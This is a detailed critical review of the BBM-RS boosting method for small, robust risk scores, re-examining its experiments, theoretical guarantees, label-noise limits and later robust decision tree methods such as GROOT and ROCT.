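Eight of the thirteen datasets were r-separated without any removals. The worst case was compasbin, at 0.68. Its task is to predict whether a convicted person will reoffend. It contains 852 men with identical records, all aged 26 to 46 with no juvenile offences and more than three earlier convictions. Of these, 542 reoffended within two years and 310 did not. Every classifier must give all 852 the same answer, so it gets at least 310 of them wrong.

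When all features are yes/no, different records are always 1 apart, so r-separateness measures only how often identical records have different labels. With numerical features, r-separateness can be high even when records with different labels are very close. Moshkovitz and colleagues required r to be at least 0.00001, and spambase meets this requirement with a separateness of 1.00. But some spam and non-spam emails differ by no more than 0.000063 in any feature, far less than the shift of 0.05 used in the experiments.

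Linear separateness, which requires a straight boundary, was at least 0.90 on seven datasets and at least 0.79 on ten. On average, it was 6.8 points lower than r-separateness. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the separation assumption is approximately correct for these data.

The classes in some datasets are very unequal in size, which makes this conclusion look stronger than it is. Only 11% of the clients in the bank data opened an account. Removing them all would leave a single class, which is separable, so the linear separateness cannot be below 0.89. The measured value is 0.90. For diabetes, the lowest possible value is 0.65 and the measured value is 0.77. Heart is better evidence, because its measured value is 0.89 and its lowest possible value is 0.56.

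Moshkovitz and colleagues also count nine datasets with a margin of at least 0.001. Their figures show seven, or nine if the margins for diabetes (0.0008) and ionosphere, a set of radar readings (0.0007), are rounded up.

### The main results

The experiments measure size by interpretation complexity (IC), the number of internal nodes in a tree or of non-zero terms in a risk score.

The experiments measure robustness by empirical robustness (ER), the average ℓ∞ distance from an example to the nearest input that the model gives the other label. The average is over 100 randomly chosen test examples that the model classified correctly. If a tree has a single test, "feature 1 at least 0.5", an example whose feature 1 is 0.7 is 0.2 away from getting the other label.

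Each cell below gives the IC, the accuracy and the ER, in that order. The second column shows the accuracy of always predicting the more common label.

| Dataset | Common label | Ordinary tree | RobDT | LCPA | BBM-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 0.76 | 414.2 / 0.83 / 0.50 | 287.9 / 0.83 / 0.50 | 14.9 / 0.82 / 0.12 | 6.0 / 0.81 / 0.50 |
| bank | 0.89 | 30.7 / 0.90 / 0.50 | 26.8 / 0.90 / 0.50 | 8.9 / 0.90 / 0.20 | 8.0 / 0.90 / 0.50 |
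| careval | 0.70 | 59.3 / 0.97 / 0.50 | 28.2 / 0.96 / 0.50 | 10.1 / 0.91 / 0.19 | 8.7 / 0.77 / 0.50 |
| diabetes | 0.65 | 31.2 / 0.74 / 0.08 | 27.9 / 0.73 / 0.08 | 6.0 / 0.76 / 0.09 | 2.1 / 0.65 / 0.15 |
| heart | 0.56 | 20.3 / 0.76 / 0.23 | 13.6 / 0.79 / 0.31 | 11.9 / 0.82 / 0.14 | 9.5 / 0.82 / 0.32 |
| mammo | 0.54 | 27.4 / 0.79 / 0.47 | 12.4 / 0.79 / 0.50 | 7.2 / 0.79 / 0.21 | 1.9 / 0.77 / 0.50 |
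| spambase | 0.61 | 153.9 / 0.92 / 0.00 | 72.3 / 0.87 / 0.04 | 29.5 / 0.88 / 0.02 | 5.6 / 0.79 / 0.05 |

The size differences are often large. On adult, a BBM-RS score used six tests on average, and its accuracy was within two points of that of a tree with 414. On mammo, BBM-RS reached an accuracy of 0.77 with about two tests, while the other methods reached 0.79. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude from the full results that BBM-RS does better on IC and ER on most datasets, with comparable accuracy.

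### Why so many robustness results are ties

BBM-RS shares the top ER with at least one other method on adult, bank, careval, ficobin, mammo and mushroom, always at 0.50. On all of these except mammo, every feature is 0 or 1, and the tree methods and BBM-RS place their thresholds halfway between, so changes of less than 0.5 do not affect the result of any test. An ordinary tree with 414 tests therefore gets the same ER as a score with six, and ER does not show which is more robust. Mammo has one numerical feature, and RobDT also reaches 0.50 there.

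An ER of 0.50 is of little use for judging real changes to such data. A client has either received an earlier call from the bank or has not, so the smallest possible change to that feature is 1. If a bank clerk records the wrong answer, that one flipped feature may change the prediction even when the ER is 0.50. Hsu and colleagues avoid this problem by counting how many yes/no features an adversary flips.

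This is a wider problem with tables of records. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports that attacks without suitable constraints produced mostly invalid inputs, and that testing with such attacks can lead a user to wrongly conclude that a model is robust. A bank client with a value of 0.49 for "called before" is one such invalid input.

LCPA's low ER on the same datasets, between 0.10 and 0.22, also comes from these impossible values. Moshkovitz and colleagues measured it with a linear program, which treats the score as a weighted sum of the features. A value of 0.1 for "called before" therefore adds a tenth of that feature's points, whereas a test with a threshold at 0.5 would add none.

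In LCPA's score for the bank data, a client who meets only the test on the employment variation rate has a total of −6 + 5 = −1. Six other features have positive points, which add up to 11. Raising all six from 0 to just over 1/11, or about 0.09, brings the weighted sum above zero and changes the answer. If we instead read the same score as yes/no tests with thresholds at 0.5, no change below 0.5 has any effect. LCPA would then tie with the other methods or, on compasbin, beat BBM-RS.

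On compasbin, BBM-RS has an ER of 0.33, while both tree methods have 0.50. A score with all its thresholds at 0.5 could not have an ER below 0.50, so either some of BBM-RS's thresholds are not 0.5 or the measurement is wrong. Moshkovitz and colleagues do not explain the figure, and the caption of their results lists compasbin among the datasets where every tree-based model scores 0.5.

The shift in BBM-RS does not help with yes/no features either. It moves values of 0 and 1 by 0.05, so a test at 0.5 gives the same answers before and after. The six datasets with only yes/no features therefore don't test the shift, which is supposed to make the model robust.

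That leaves five datasets on which BBM-RS alone has the highest ER: bank2 (a version of the bank data with ten numerical features), diabetes, heart, ionosphere and spambase. On heart and spambase, its lead over RobDT is only 0.01. The standard errors on heart are 0.02 for both methods, so the lead there could easily be chance.

### ER is not robust accuracy

The theorem about BBM-RS bounds robust accuracy, but the experiments report ER. ER covers only the examples a model classifies correctly, so extra mistakes do not lower it. ER is also an average, so it can be high even when many examples are close to the boundary. Suppose half of one model's correctly classified examples are 0.01 away from the other label and half are 0.59 away, while all of another model's are 0.20 away. The first model has the higher ER, 0.30 against 0.20, but an adversary with a radius of 0.05 can flip half of its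 correct answers and none of the second model's.

If a model splits yes/no features at 0.5, a change of 0.05 can't alter any answer, so its robust accuracy at that radius equals its published ordinary accuracy. On careval, robust accuracy is 0.97 for the ordinary tree and 0.77 for BBM-RS, even though they tie on ER. On mushroom, it is 1.00 and 0.97. Among the datasets where the two tie at 0.50, BBM-RS has the higher robust accuracy only on ficobin, by 0.72 to 0.71.

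For numerical features we would need new measurements, which for BBM-RS take only one prediction per shifted test example.

### When a constant answer does as well

A model that always gives the same answer has an IC of zero and an unlimited ER. It would therefore score best on both measures on every dataset, so only accuracy can show whether a small, stable model has learned anything.

On diabetes, BBM-RS has an accuracy of 0.65, the same as always predicting the more common label, but it still counts as the best method there for both size and robustness. On bank and bank2, its accuracy is 0.90, compared with 0.89 for always predicting the more common label. The other methods do little better on these two datasets, so it is easy to come within three points of the best.

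The direction of the features may explain the result on diabetes. Of the 768 patients, 268 (35%) have diabetes, but Moshkovitz and colleagues list 65% of the labels as positive, so "positive" apparently means healthy. A high glucose reading would then indicate the negative class, while BBM-RS awards points only for high values. Unless someone had reversed such features first, the algorithm would have found few useful tests. Its scores had only 2.1 tests on average, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

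BBM-RS is more than three points behind the best method on four datasets: careval, diabetes, ionosphere and spambase. The largest gap is 20 points, on careval. The shift cannot cause this gap, since all of careval's features are yes/no. The size limit and the form of the model cannot explain most of it either, because LCPA also learns risk scores and reaches 0.91 with about ten terms, compared with about nine for BBM-RS. But LCPA, unlike BBM-RS, can subtract points for an answer. The experiments do not include a version of BBM-RS with reversed copies of the features, which would show how much this restriction worsens the results.

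Two further results count against the idea that BBM-RS does best where its assumption holds. Mushroom is the only dataset with a linear separateness of 1.00, yet BBM-RS has an accuracy of 0.97 there and every other method reaches 1.00. Both kinds of tree are close in average size to the BBM-RS scores on that dataset. On breastcancer, which has a linear separateness of 0.97, LCPA matches BBM-RS's accuracy of 0.96 with 6 terms instead of 11 and has an ER of 0.28 instead of 0.27.

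### What the size comparison leaves out

The depth limits in these experiments did little to keep the trees small. Moshkovitz and colleagues never set the maximum depth below 5, which allows 31 tests. On bank, bank2 and ficobin, the ordinary trees had an average depth of 5.0 and between 30 and 31 tests, almost the most that limit allows. A tree of depth 3 has at most seven tests and might have been nearly as accurate on bank, where always giving the same answer has an accuracy of 0.89. BBM-RS can have fewer than five tests, because it may pick the same test repeatedly or stop early.

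The counting method also favours risk scores, because it counts a test once in a score, however often BBM-RS picks it, but three times in a tree that uses it in three branches. The tree counts must include these repetitions, although Moshkovitz and colleagues, in a post about the paper, describe IC as the number of unique pairs of feature and threshold. The adult data have 36 yes/no features, each with only one useful threshold, so a tree can have at most 36 different tests, but the reported IC is 414.

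Counting each distinct test only once would shrink the gap considerably. On adult, the ordinary tree would have at most 36 tests, still six times as many as BBM-RS. On compasbin, it would have at most 12 instead of 67.8, compared with 7.6 for BBM-RS. But a tree that uses 12 tests in 68 places is harder to read than a list of 12 tests, so this count would understate the complexity of trees.

If we measure the trees by depth and leave the risk scores' figures unchanged, BBM-RS is best on six datasets instead of nine, losing its lead on bank, heart and ionosphere. On heart, for example, the ordinary tree has an average depth of 6.0 (depth is the largest number of questions needed for one patient), while the BBM-RS score has 9.5 tests.

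### Changing the shift

Moshkovitz and colleagues also varied the shift τ to see how it affects the three goals. On spambase, they report these results, with the figures for 0.05 coming from the main experiment:

| Shift | IC | ER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.5 | 0.006 |
| 0.05 | 5.6 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 0.33 |

A larger shift thus makes the model both smaller and more robust. Moshkovitz and colleagues take this as evidence that interpretability and robustness go together. They also report that accuracy falls as the shift grows, but they show it only by the size of the dots in a chart, so the accuracy at an ER of 0.33 is unclear. At an ER of 0.05, accuracy is 0.79, already 13 points below that of the ordinary tree.

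The same pattern also has a less encouraging explanation. The shift reverses the order of examples that differ by less than 2τ. At τ = 0.25, a feature therefore helps to separate two examples with opposite labels only if they differ by more than half of its range. As τ grows, fewer tests are better than guessing, so the algorithm stops sooner or reuses the same few tests. The remaining tests need large changes to flip, so ER rises. Eventually no useful test is left, and the algorithm produces a constant model, which is as small and robust as possible but useless for prediction.

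In a separate experiment, they trained a score and measured its accuracy using only its first test, its first two tests and so on. Accuracy generally rose as they added tests. Both experiments show a drawback of small size that is not visible in the main comparison, which counts wins on each measure separately.

### Where the results hold up

On the heart dataset, BBM-RS does well on all three measures. Its accuracy of 0.82 equals that of LCPA and is far above the 0.56 of a constant answer. Compared with RobDT, it is three points more accurate, uses 9.5 tests instead of 13.6 and has practically the same ER. Its ER of 0.32 is well above the shift of 0.05, and it is not only a result of thresholds at 0.5, since seven of the 20 features are numerical.

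Even this result comes from a small dataset. Each test set has only 90 patients, of whom BBM-RS classifies about 74 correctly, so ER can't have been measured on 100 different examples. The ten random splits also reuse the same 270 patients, so the standard errors probably understate the uncertainty.

The trade-off is clearer on ionosphere. BBM-RS has an ER of 0.28, compared with 0.25 for RobDT and 0.15 for the ordinary tree, and its trees are the smallest on average. But its accuracy is 0.86, compared with 0.92 for RobDT. Whether the extra robustness justifies the lower accuracy depends on how large the likely changes to the inputs are. Measuring robust accuracy at a few chosen radii would show this directly.

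### Later comparisons

Moshkovitz and colleagues published code for running all four methods on each dataset, but no one else appears to have published a repetition of the BBM-RS experiments. In *Tree of Concepts*, Cho, Li and colleagues (2026) cite the 2021 paper for the point that a tree's hard splits can be brittle, but they train only ordinary trees and other models. Vos and Verwer compare their exact method with two newer greedy methods for robust trees, GROOT and TREANT, but not with BBM-RS.

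In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) tested part of the argument on some of the same data. They looked for the radius at which an adversary reduces the accuracy of an ordinary random forest by a tenth. On adult and two other datasets, about credit and fraud, this radius tended to shrink as the trees became deeper. Depth had no clear effect on ionosphere, so the results support a link between small trees and robustness only on the larger datasets. The three researchers also encoded categories as numbers rather than as yes/no features, so their version of adult avoids the automatic tie at 0.50.

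*Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) compares RiskSLIM, the approach behind LCPA, with other models on the adult dataset. It measures how often each model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. RiskSLIM did so 88.1% of the time with an average size of 23, and a decision tree did so 86.9% of the time with an average size of 156. This agrees with the 2021 finding that a short risk score can compete with a much larger tree on these data, although the comparison doesn't cover BBM-RS or robustness.

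## What the proofs promise on real data

The 2021 theorem gives a number of tests and a radius for every margin, so we can calculate its guarantee for each of the thirteen datasets. To guarantee a robust accuracy of 95%, a BBM-RS score needs about 220 tests at the largest measured margin and about six trillion at the smallest. None of the thirteen experiments met its conditions, so the theorem does not guarantee their good results.

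### The guarantee in numbers

After the shift, the proof guarantees a test in every round that beats guessing by γ/4. This gives T = 8·ln(1/ε)/γ² tests and a radius of γ/2. For an error of 5%, T is about 24/γ². The table applies these two formulas to the measured margins and compares the results with the scores that BBM-RS learned. Moshkovitz and colleagues published the margins, sizes and ER values, but not the guaranteed radius or number of tests, which follow from their margins by simple arithmetic.

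| Dataset | Removed | Margin γ | Guaranteed radius | ER found | Tests for 95% | Tests used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank | 10% | 0.33 | 0.165 | 0.50 | 220 | 8.0 |
| ficobin | 30% | 0.33 | 0.165 | 0.50 | 220 | 11.8 |
| compasbin | 35% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 600 | 7.6 |
| mammo | 21% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 1,200 | 1.9 |
| mushroom | 0% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 60,000 | 9.9 |
| careval | 4% | 0.003 | 0.0015 | 0.50 | 2.7 million | 8.7 |
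| adult | 16% | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.50 | 24 million | 6.0 |
| diabetes | 23% | 0.0008 | 0.0004 | 0.15 | 37 million | 2.1 |
| ionosphere | 5% | 0.0007 | 0.00035 | 0.28 | 49 million | 6.8 |
| heart | 11% | 0.0003 | 0.00015 | 0.32 | 270 million | 9.5 |
| breastcancer | 3% | 0.0003 | 0.00015 | 0.27 | 270 million | 11.0 |
| bank2 | 9% | 0.00002 | 0.00001 | 0.50 | 60 billion | 4.5 |
| spambase | 6% | 0.000002 | 0.000001 | 0.05 | 6 trillion | 5.6 |

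The second column shows the share of examples that Moshkovitz and colleagues had to remove before the rest had any margin. If the ages in the data span 50 years, a guaranteed radius of 0.00015 is less than three days of age.

The guaranteed number of tests counts repetitions, so it overstates the length of the list. The adult data have only 36 useful tests, one for each yes/no feature. A score built in 24 million rounds would therefore have at most 36 lines. Each line would be worth more than 600,000 points on average, so the score would no longer use small whole numbers.

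The theorem assumes features between −1 and 1, but the margins were measured on features between 0 and 1. If the boundary lies at a weighted sum of 1/2, rescaling the features to run from −1 to 1 doubles the margin and divides the number of tests by four. For a measured margin of 0.33, the number falls from 220 to 55. The radius stays the same as a share of each feature's range. If the boundary lies close to 0 or 1, rescaling barely reduces the number of tests.

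Calculating the coin-flip probabilities directly, instead of using Hoeffding's inequality, roughly halves the number of tests again. In the best case, about 25 tests are then enough for bank and ficobin, within the experiments' limit of 30 rounds. But even with both improvements, the guarantee still requires about 6,800 tests for mushroom and 30 million for heart.

### Why the theorem does not cover the experiments

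The four datasets with margins of 0.14 or more reached those margins only after Moshkovitz and colleagues removed 10% to 35% of the examples. They did this only to measure separateness, so BBM-RS trained on data that still included such examples.

The proof requires a shift below γ, but the experiments used 0.05, which is more than the whole margin on the other nine datasets. Mushroom is the only dataset that needed no removals, and the theorem would cover it with a shift of 0.01.

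The early stopping rule also conflicts with the proof. BBM-RS stopped when no test was right on more than 51% of the weight, but on data with a margin of 0.001, the proof relies on tests that may be right on only 50.025% of the weight after the shift. The proof's guarantee exceeds 51% only if the margin is above 0.04, which excludes the same nine datasets.

We could meet the conditions on the other four datasets by removing the misfits before training, as adversarial pruning does for r-separation. On ficobin, a score with 220 tests would then have a robust accuracy of at least 95% on the 70% of examples that remain, and so at least 66% on all training examples, compared with 52% for a constant answer. On mammo, the same calculation gives 75% with 1,200 tests. On bank, it gives about 86%, which is lower than the 89% for a constant answer.

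However, the radius means least on these datasets, because bank, ficobin and compasbin have only yes/no features and mammo has only one numerical feature. On the six datasets with several numerical features, where small changes do occur, the largest guaranteed radius is 0.0004.

### Identical records with different outcomes

Some of the removals reflect a limit of the data that no learning method can overcome. The clearest case is the group of 852 identical records in the recidivism data (compasbin), of which 542 belong to men who reoffended and 310 to men who did not.

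Such a group breaks the assumption behind boosting, which is that every possible weighting has a useful test. If we split all the weight equally between the 542 and the 310, every test is right on exactly half of it, because a test gives all 852 men the same answer.

Suppose Boost-by-Majority runs for five rounds with p = 2/3, and the first round's test calls all the men in this group reoffenders. In the second round, each of the 542 has a weight of 2/9 and each of the 310 a weight of 4/9. The totals are about 120 and 138, so the weights now favour the opposite answer. If the next two tests still call the men reoffenders, three of the five votes agree, which decides the majority, and the weights of all 852 fall to zero.

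The 310 men are only 4.5% of the 6,907 people in the data. Other groups of identical records account for the rest of the 32% that Moshkovitz and colleagues had to remove for r-separation. Since all the features are yes/no, having to remove 32% also means that no classifier can be right about more than 68% of these people. BBM-RS reached 0.66 on its test data and the two tree methods reached 0.67, so the low accuracy of all three is mainly due to the twelve features. Recording exact ages instead of four age limits might distinguish some of the men.

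The BBM-RS score also leaves out this uncertainty because it gives only a yes/no answer. Predicting that one of the 852 men will reoffend is wrong 36% of the time. A risk score in Ustun and Rudin's sense outputs a probability, so it could show a 64% chance of reoffending.

### Why counting the removals is hard

For r-separation, a matching algorithm finds the fewest examples to remove, because every conflict involves just two examples too close together. For linear separation, three examples can conflict even when any two are compatible. Suppose (1, 0) and (0, 1) are positive, (1, 1) is negative, and the boundary is w·x = 0. Classifying all three correctly would require two positive weights with a negative sum, which is impossible.

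Finding the fewest removals is NP-hard, and Moshkovitz and colleagues cite a 2003 paper by Ben-David, Eiron and Long for this. A short construction with conflicts like this one shows why. It starts from vertex cover, a standard NP-hard problem where the goal is to find the smallest set of dots in a network such that every line has at least one end in the set.

1. Create one feature for each dot.
2. For each dot, add a positive example with a 1 in that dot's feature and 0 elsewhere.
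3. For each line, add a negative example with a 1 in the features of its two ends and 0 elsewhere.

If the example for a line and the examples for both of its ends all remain, they conflict as above. So for every line, we must remove at least one of the three. Removing the example for an end is never worse than removing the line's own example, because it resolves the same conflict and may resolve others. We can therefore assume that we remove only examples for dots, and these dots must cover every line.

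Removing any set of dots that covers every line is also enough to separate the data. If each remaining dot has a weight of 1 and each removed dot a weight of −2, each remaining positive example has a sum of 1. Every line has at least one removed end, so its negative example has a sum of at most 1 − 2 = −1. These weights separate the data, and the fewest removals needed equal the size of the smallest cover.

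With three dots A, B and C and lines A–B and B–C, for example, removing B's example is enough, because the weights (1, −2, 1) separate the other four examples. A fast method for finding the fewest removals in general would also solve vertex cover, and nobody knows a fast method for that.

The removals in the table are therefore only upper limits, and the margins are not the best possible. A different boundary or a few more removals might give a much larger margin.

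### Wrong labels

A dataset may also lack a margin because some labels are wrong. The standard model of such errors is random classification noise, in which each label flips independently with the same probability η. Long and Servedio (2009) proved in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that a large family of boosting methods, including AdaBoost, can fail badly under this noise even when the correct labels have a margin.

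These methods choose the voting weights that minimise the total loss. An example's loss depends on its lead z, the weighted vote for its label minus the weighted vote against it. In AdaBoost the loss is e^(−z). The loss is convex, so each time z falls by one, the loss rises by at least as much as it did the time before.

Long and Servedio use four positive examples, two of them identical, and two base classifiers that return the values of the two features. In a version with a margin of 0.05 and 10% noise, minimizing AdaBoost's loss numerically gives the classifiers weights of about 1.27 and 2.01.

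| Example | Copies | Total with weights (1, 0) | Total with weights (1.27, 2.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.27 |
| (0.05, −0.05) | 2 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| (0.05, 0.25) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.57 |

The weights (1, 0) classify all four examples correctly. But noise gives a tenth of the copies of (1, 0) a negative label, and a large first weight makes the loss on these very high. Minimizing the loss therefore keeps the first weight low, which leaves the totals of the other three examples near zero. Raising the second weight increases the total of (0.05, 0.25) by five times as much as it lowers the total of each copy of (0.05, −0.05). This reduces the overall loss but misclassifies both copies, which are half of the four examples.

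Long and Servedio prove that for every convex cost of this kind and every noise rate between 0 and 1/2, some dataset like this one leads to an error of one half. Neither stopping early nor limiting the total of the weights helps. They also ran tests with 21 features, each either −1 or 1. The majority vote of all 21 features was right on every example before Long and Servedio flipped 10% of the labels. After 100 rounds, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost.

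They note that their result does not apply to Boost-by-Majority, because its loss function, an example's failure probability, can never exceed 1 and is not convex. In a five-round run, the method gives no weight to a mislabelled example after three wrong votes. By contrast, if each of AdaBoost's tests is right on 2/3 of the weight, an example with five wrong votes ends up with 32 times the weight of one with five right votes.

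BrownBoost, Freund's adaptive successor to Boost-by-Majority, also uses a non-convex loss function, and Freund claimed that it overcomes random label noise. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* supports this claim with experiments and gives a rule of thumb for setting BrownBoost's input parameters. These experiments test a method with unequal real-valued weights, which BBM-RS cannot use.

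None of this extends the 2021 proof to noisy data. Long and Servedio's argument does not cover Boost-by-Majority, but that does not prove that Boost-by-Majority tolerates noise. The bound on the number of rounds still requires a useful test under every weighting. Suppose the margin is 1/3 before the labels flip and 1/6 after the shift. The single-feature theorem then guarantees a test better than guessing only while mislabelled examples carry less than 1/7 (about 14.3%) of the weight. With 10% noise, they start below this limit. But if the first two tests are right on every clean example and wrong on every mislabelled one, the mislabelled examples' share of the weight rises from 10% to 13.5% and then to 17.9%. By the third round the guarantee no longer applies, even though good tests are still available.

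The shift causes another problem because it depends on the recorded label. BBM-RS lowers the features of a positive example to protect it, but raises them if the example is mislabeled as negative. The finished score may then robustly give the example the wrong label.

Other boosting methods do have a proof for noisy data. Kalai and Servedio, in *Boosting in the Presence of Noise*, show that a modified version of an earlier algorithm brings the error arbitrarily close to the noise rate. Long and Servedio add that no method that works with arbitrary weak learners can guarantee a lower error. But these methods build branching programs (diagrams in which different paths can merge) and divide the data into separate groups during training. Their guarantee doesn't require the result to be a single list of points or a monotone model.

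Researchers disagree about the cause of the failure. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute it to the type of model, a weighted sum of base classifiers, and not to the convex cost or the algorithm. BBM-RS has a non-convex cost but produces this type of model, so their diagnosis is a reason for caution about BBM-RS.

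### Does a smaller model help the reader?

The table counts tests on the assumption that fewer tests are easier to understand. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) gives reason for caution about this kind of assumption. It reports an online study in which people used explanations to predict an AI's decisions on artificial time series, and it recommends checking any computed quality measure against what people manage to do. It also warns that prediction is only one part of understanding, because participants might learn to associate a shape with an answer without grasping the rule. Similarly, a bank clerk could add up a client's points without knowing why they are reasonable.

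*Literati* (2026), which describes a way to learn compact trees, argues that small size is what most directly helps a reader reproduce a model's predictions by hand. This claim is narrower and more plausible than the claim that small models are easier to understand. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, accepts size as a common measure of interpretability for tabular data with meaningful features, but adds that a smaller model isn't always more interpretable.

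*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) compared how well people did with several ways of explaining a model's answers. With everything else equal, they did best with the simplest one, a plain linear model, but the order reversed once the analysis took into account how sparse the dataset was. People who received random explanations still answered 54.8% of the questions correctly, so correct answers may owe little to the explanation.

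A study in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) bears more directly on tree size. It gave 46 graduate students a decision tree and a rule list about diabetes risk and asked five questions, such as which patients' risk depended on whether they smoked. The students did as well or better with the tree, although it was much larger, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02). The study compared two kinds of model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of size, and all the students had a background in machine learning. But it is evidence against ranking different kinds of model by their number of tests, as the 2021 comparison does with trees and risk scores.

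Another argument for risk scores does not depend on counting. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (2015) points out that a tree's hierarchy makes it hard to see how much each input matters compared with the others. A score's points show this directly. A tree still has the advantage for a single decision, because that needs only the tests on one path. None of these studies compared scores with trees by testing them on the people who would use them, such as doctors or bank staff.

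*Optimal Explanations of Linear Models* (2019) suggests letting users define interpretability and then measuring how much accuracy a model loses by meeting their definition. A theorem can still bound the number of tests, but the users then decide whether that bound is useful.

### Could the method work where the bound does not?

Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem may not hold on data that are not perfectly separable, but point out that BBM-RS can still be applied. This is a fair defence, because a worst-case bound has to cover the hardest data its assumptions allow, and real data may be much easier.

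The difference can be as large as on the Mushroom dataset, where the formula requires 60,000 tests for an accuracy of 95% and BBM-RS reached 97% with about ten. A score from the 2015 work on scoring systems makes no errors on the same task, using seven whole-number coefficients. Three of the coefficients have the same value and are for odours that exclude each other, so they can share a line and the score fits on five lines.

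Part of the difference comes from the definition of the margin, which is the smallest value of y(w·x) over all the examples. Suppose 999 examples have y(w·x) of at least 0.3 and one has only 0.001. The margin is 0.001, and the formula gives 24 million tests. Without that one example, the margin is at least 0.3 and the formula gives at most 267 tests, while training accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. Moshkovitz and colleagues report one margin for each dataset, after removing only the examples on the wrong side of the boundary. A curve of the margin against the share of examples removed would show much better how much the theorem guarantees on these datasets.

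The proof also assumes every round offers only the minimum gain, but in practice the early tests are often far better. On the heart dataset, the proof guarantees only a test that beats guessing by less than 0.01 percentage points, yet the finished scores classified 82% of the patients correctly with fewer than ten tests.

If the bound is that loose, though, we cannot use it to predict where the method will work. The formula requires more tests on heart than on diabetes, but BBM-RS did well on heart and no better than a constant answer on diabetes. On breastcancer, which has the same tiny margin as heart, its accuracy was 0.96. The measured margins do not predict these results, so the evidence for using BBM-RS on such data comes from the experiments.

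A user can still get a guarantee for a particular score, without assuming any margin, by using it to classify shifted test examples. If the score correctly classifies the shifted records of 72 out of 90 heart patients not used in training, its robust accuracy on those patients is exactly 80%. For new patients from the same population, the usual 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%. The width of this interval depends on the number of test patients.

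## 2021 to 2026: computing the best robust tree of a fixed size

A second kind of guarantee needs no margin or other assumption about the data. The user fixes the depth of the tree and the radius, and a solver searches for the tree with the highest robust accuracy on the training examples. If the search finishes, it proves that no other tree of that depth does better on those examples. ROCT, by Vos and Verwer, was the first method to do this. In practice, solvers have mostly completed the proof only up to depth two, which allows three tests. At that depth, the best trees' robust accuracy is on average only two or three percentage points higher than that of trees built by a fast greedy method.

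### Faster greedy trees

Chen and colleagues' rule scores a split by its worst case, but their fast version for boosted trees checks only four cases and can miss the worst one. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2021) gives a formula that computes the worst case directly. Its method, GROOT, is greedy like CART and also uses Gini impurity.

As in the rule of Chen and colleagues, the adversary brings the share of negatives that go left as close as possible to the share of positives that go left. If it can make the two shares equal by moving examples within reach of the threshold, the split gains nothing. Otherwise, it gets closest by sending all the movable examples of one class left and all those of the other class right.

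Suppose a node has 10 negative and 10 positive examples, with a weighted impurity of 10. A threshold puts 9 negatives and 1 positive on the left and the rest on the right, which lowers the impurity to 3.6. However, three of the negatives on the left and three of the positives on the right are close enough to the threshold that a perturbation could move them across it. The left side always keeps at least 6 negatives and can have at most 4 positives, so the two classes can't be equal in number there. In the worst case, the left side has 6 negatives and 4 positives, and the right side has 4 negatives and 6 positives. The impurity is then 9.6, only slightly lower than before the split.

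The formula needs only a few counts, which are easy to update as the threshold moves along the sorted examples, so the work per candidate split doesn't grow with the size of the dataset. Vos and Verwer report training times of seconds to minutes, whereas earlier methods could take hours. GROOT also accepts a separate limit on how far the adversary can move each feature in each direction, so the insurer from the first section could let the adversary lower a blood alcohol reading but not raise it.

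Guo and colleagues published another fast greedy method, FPRDT, in 2022. According to Demirören, GROOT and FPRDT both take time of order n log n for n examples. TREANT, a more flexible greedy method from 2020, and the rule of Chen and colleagues take time of order n². For 10,000 examples, that is about 130,000 steps compared with 100 million, ignoring constant factors. TREANT is also slow because it runs an iterative solver for every split it learns.

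### What robust forests cost to check

GROOT's rule can also grow the trees of a random forest. Gerlach and colleagues tuned several kinds of ensemble for both ordinary and robust accuracy on six datasets, then measured how long it took to train and verify them. These are their medians for ionosphere, at a radius of 0.04:

| Ensemble | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
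| Ordinary forest | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.15 s |
| Forest with the rule of Chen and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.28 s |
| GROOT forest | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.53 s |
| Boosted stumps of Andriushchenko and Hein | 0.92 | 0.90 | 36 s |
| TREANT forest | 0.91 | 0.88 | 2,905 s |

Robust training helped much more on a dataset of card fraud. At a radius of only 0.00015, the ordinary forest had a robust accuracy of 0.10, while GROOT's had 0.76. On the adult dataset, the ordinary forest reached 0.84, and robust training added at most one percentage point.

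Some models that were fast to train were slow to verify. Gerlach and colleagues verified the models with Kantchelian and colleagues' exact program. The GROOT forests and the forests trained with Chen and colleagues' rule took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train, whereas verifying the boosted stumps took about a tenth of their training time. Verification time also rose steeply, perhaps exponentially, with the depth and number of trees. This matters during tuning because every candidate model must be verified separately.

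A single tree avoids most of this cost, because its robust accuracy is easy to calculate.

### Where greedy choice fails

Neither GROOT nor FPRDT guarantees that the finished tree is close to the best one. Four points are enough to show why:

| Label | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| − | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| + | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| + | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| − | 0.75 | 0.75 |

These points form the parity of two features, where no first split gives any gain, so ordinary greedy learning can fail too. A method that stops for this reason predicts one class everywhere and has a robust accuracy of one half. But a tree that tests feature 1 at 0.5 and then feature 2 at 0.5 in both branches classifies all four points correctly at every radius below 0.25.

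Vos and Verwer tested GROOT and TREANT on a larger dataset with this pattern. Neither found a good split, while ROCT found the optimal tree.

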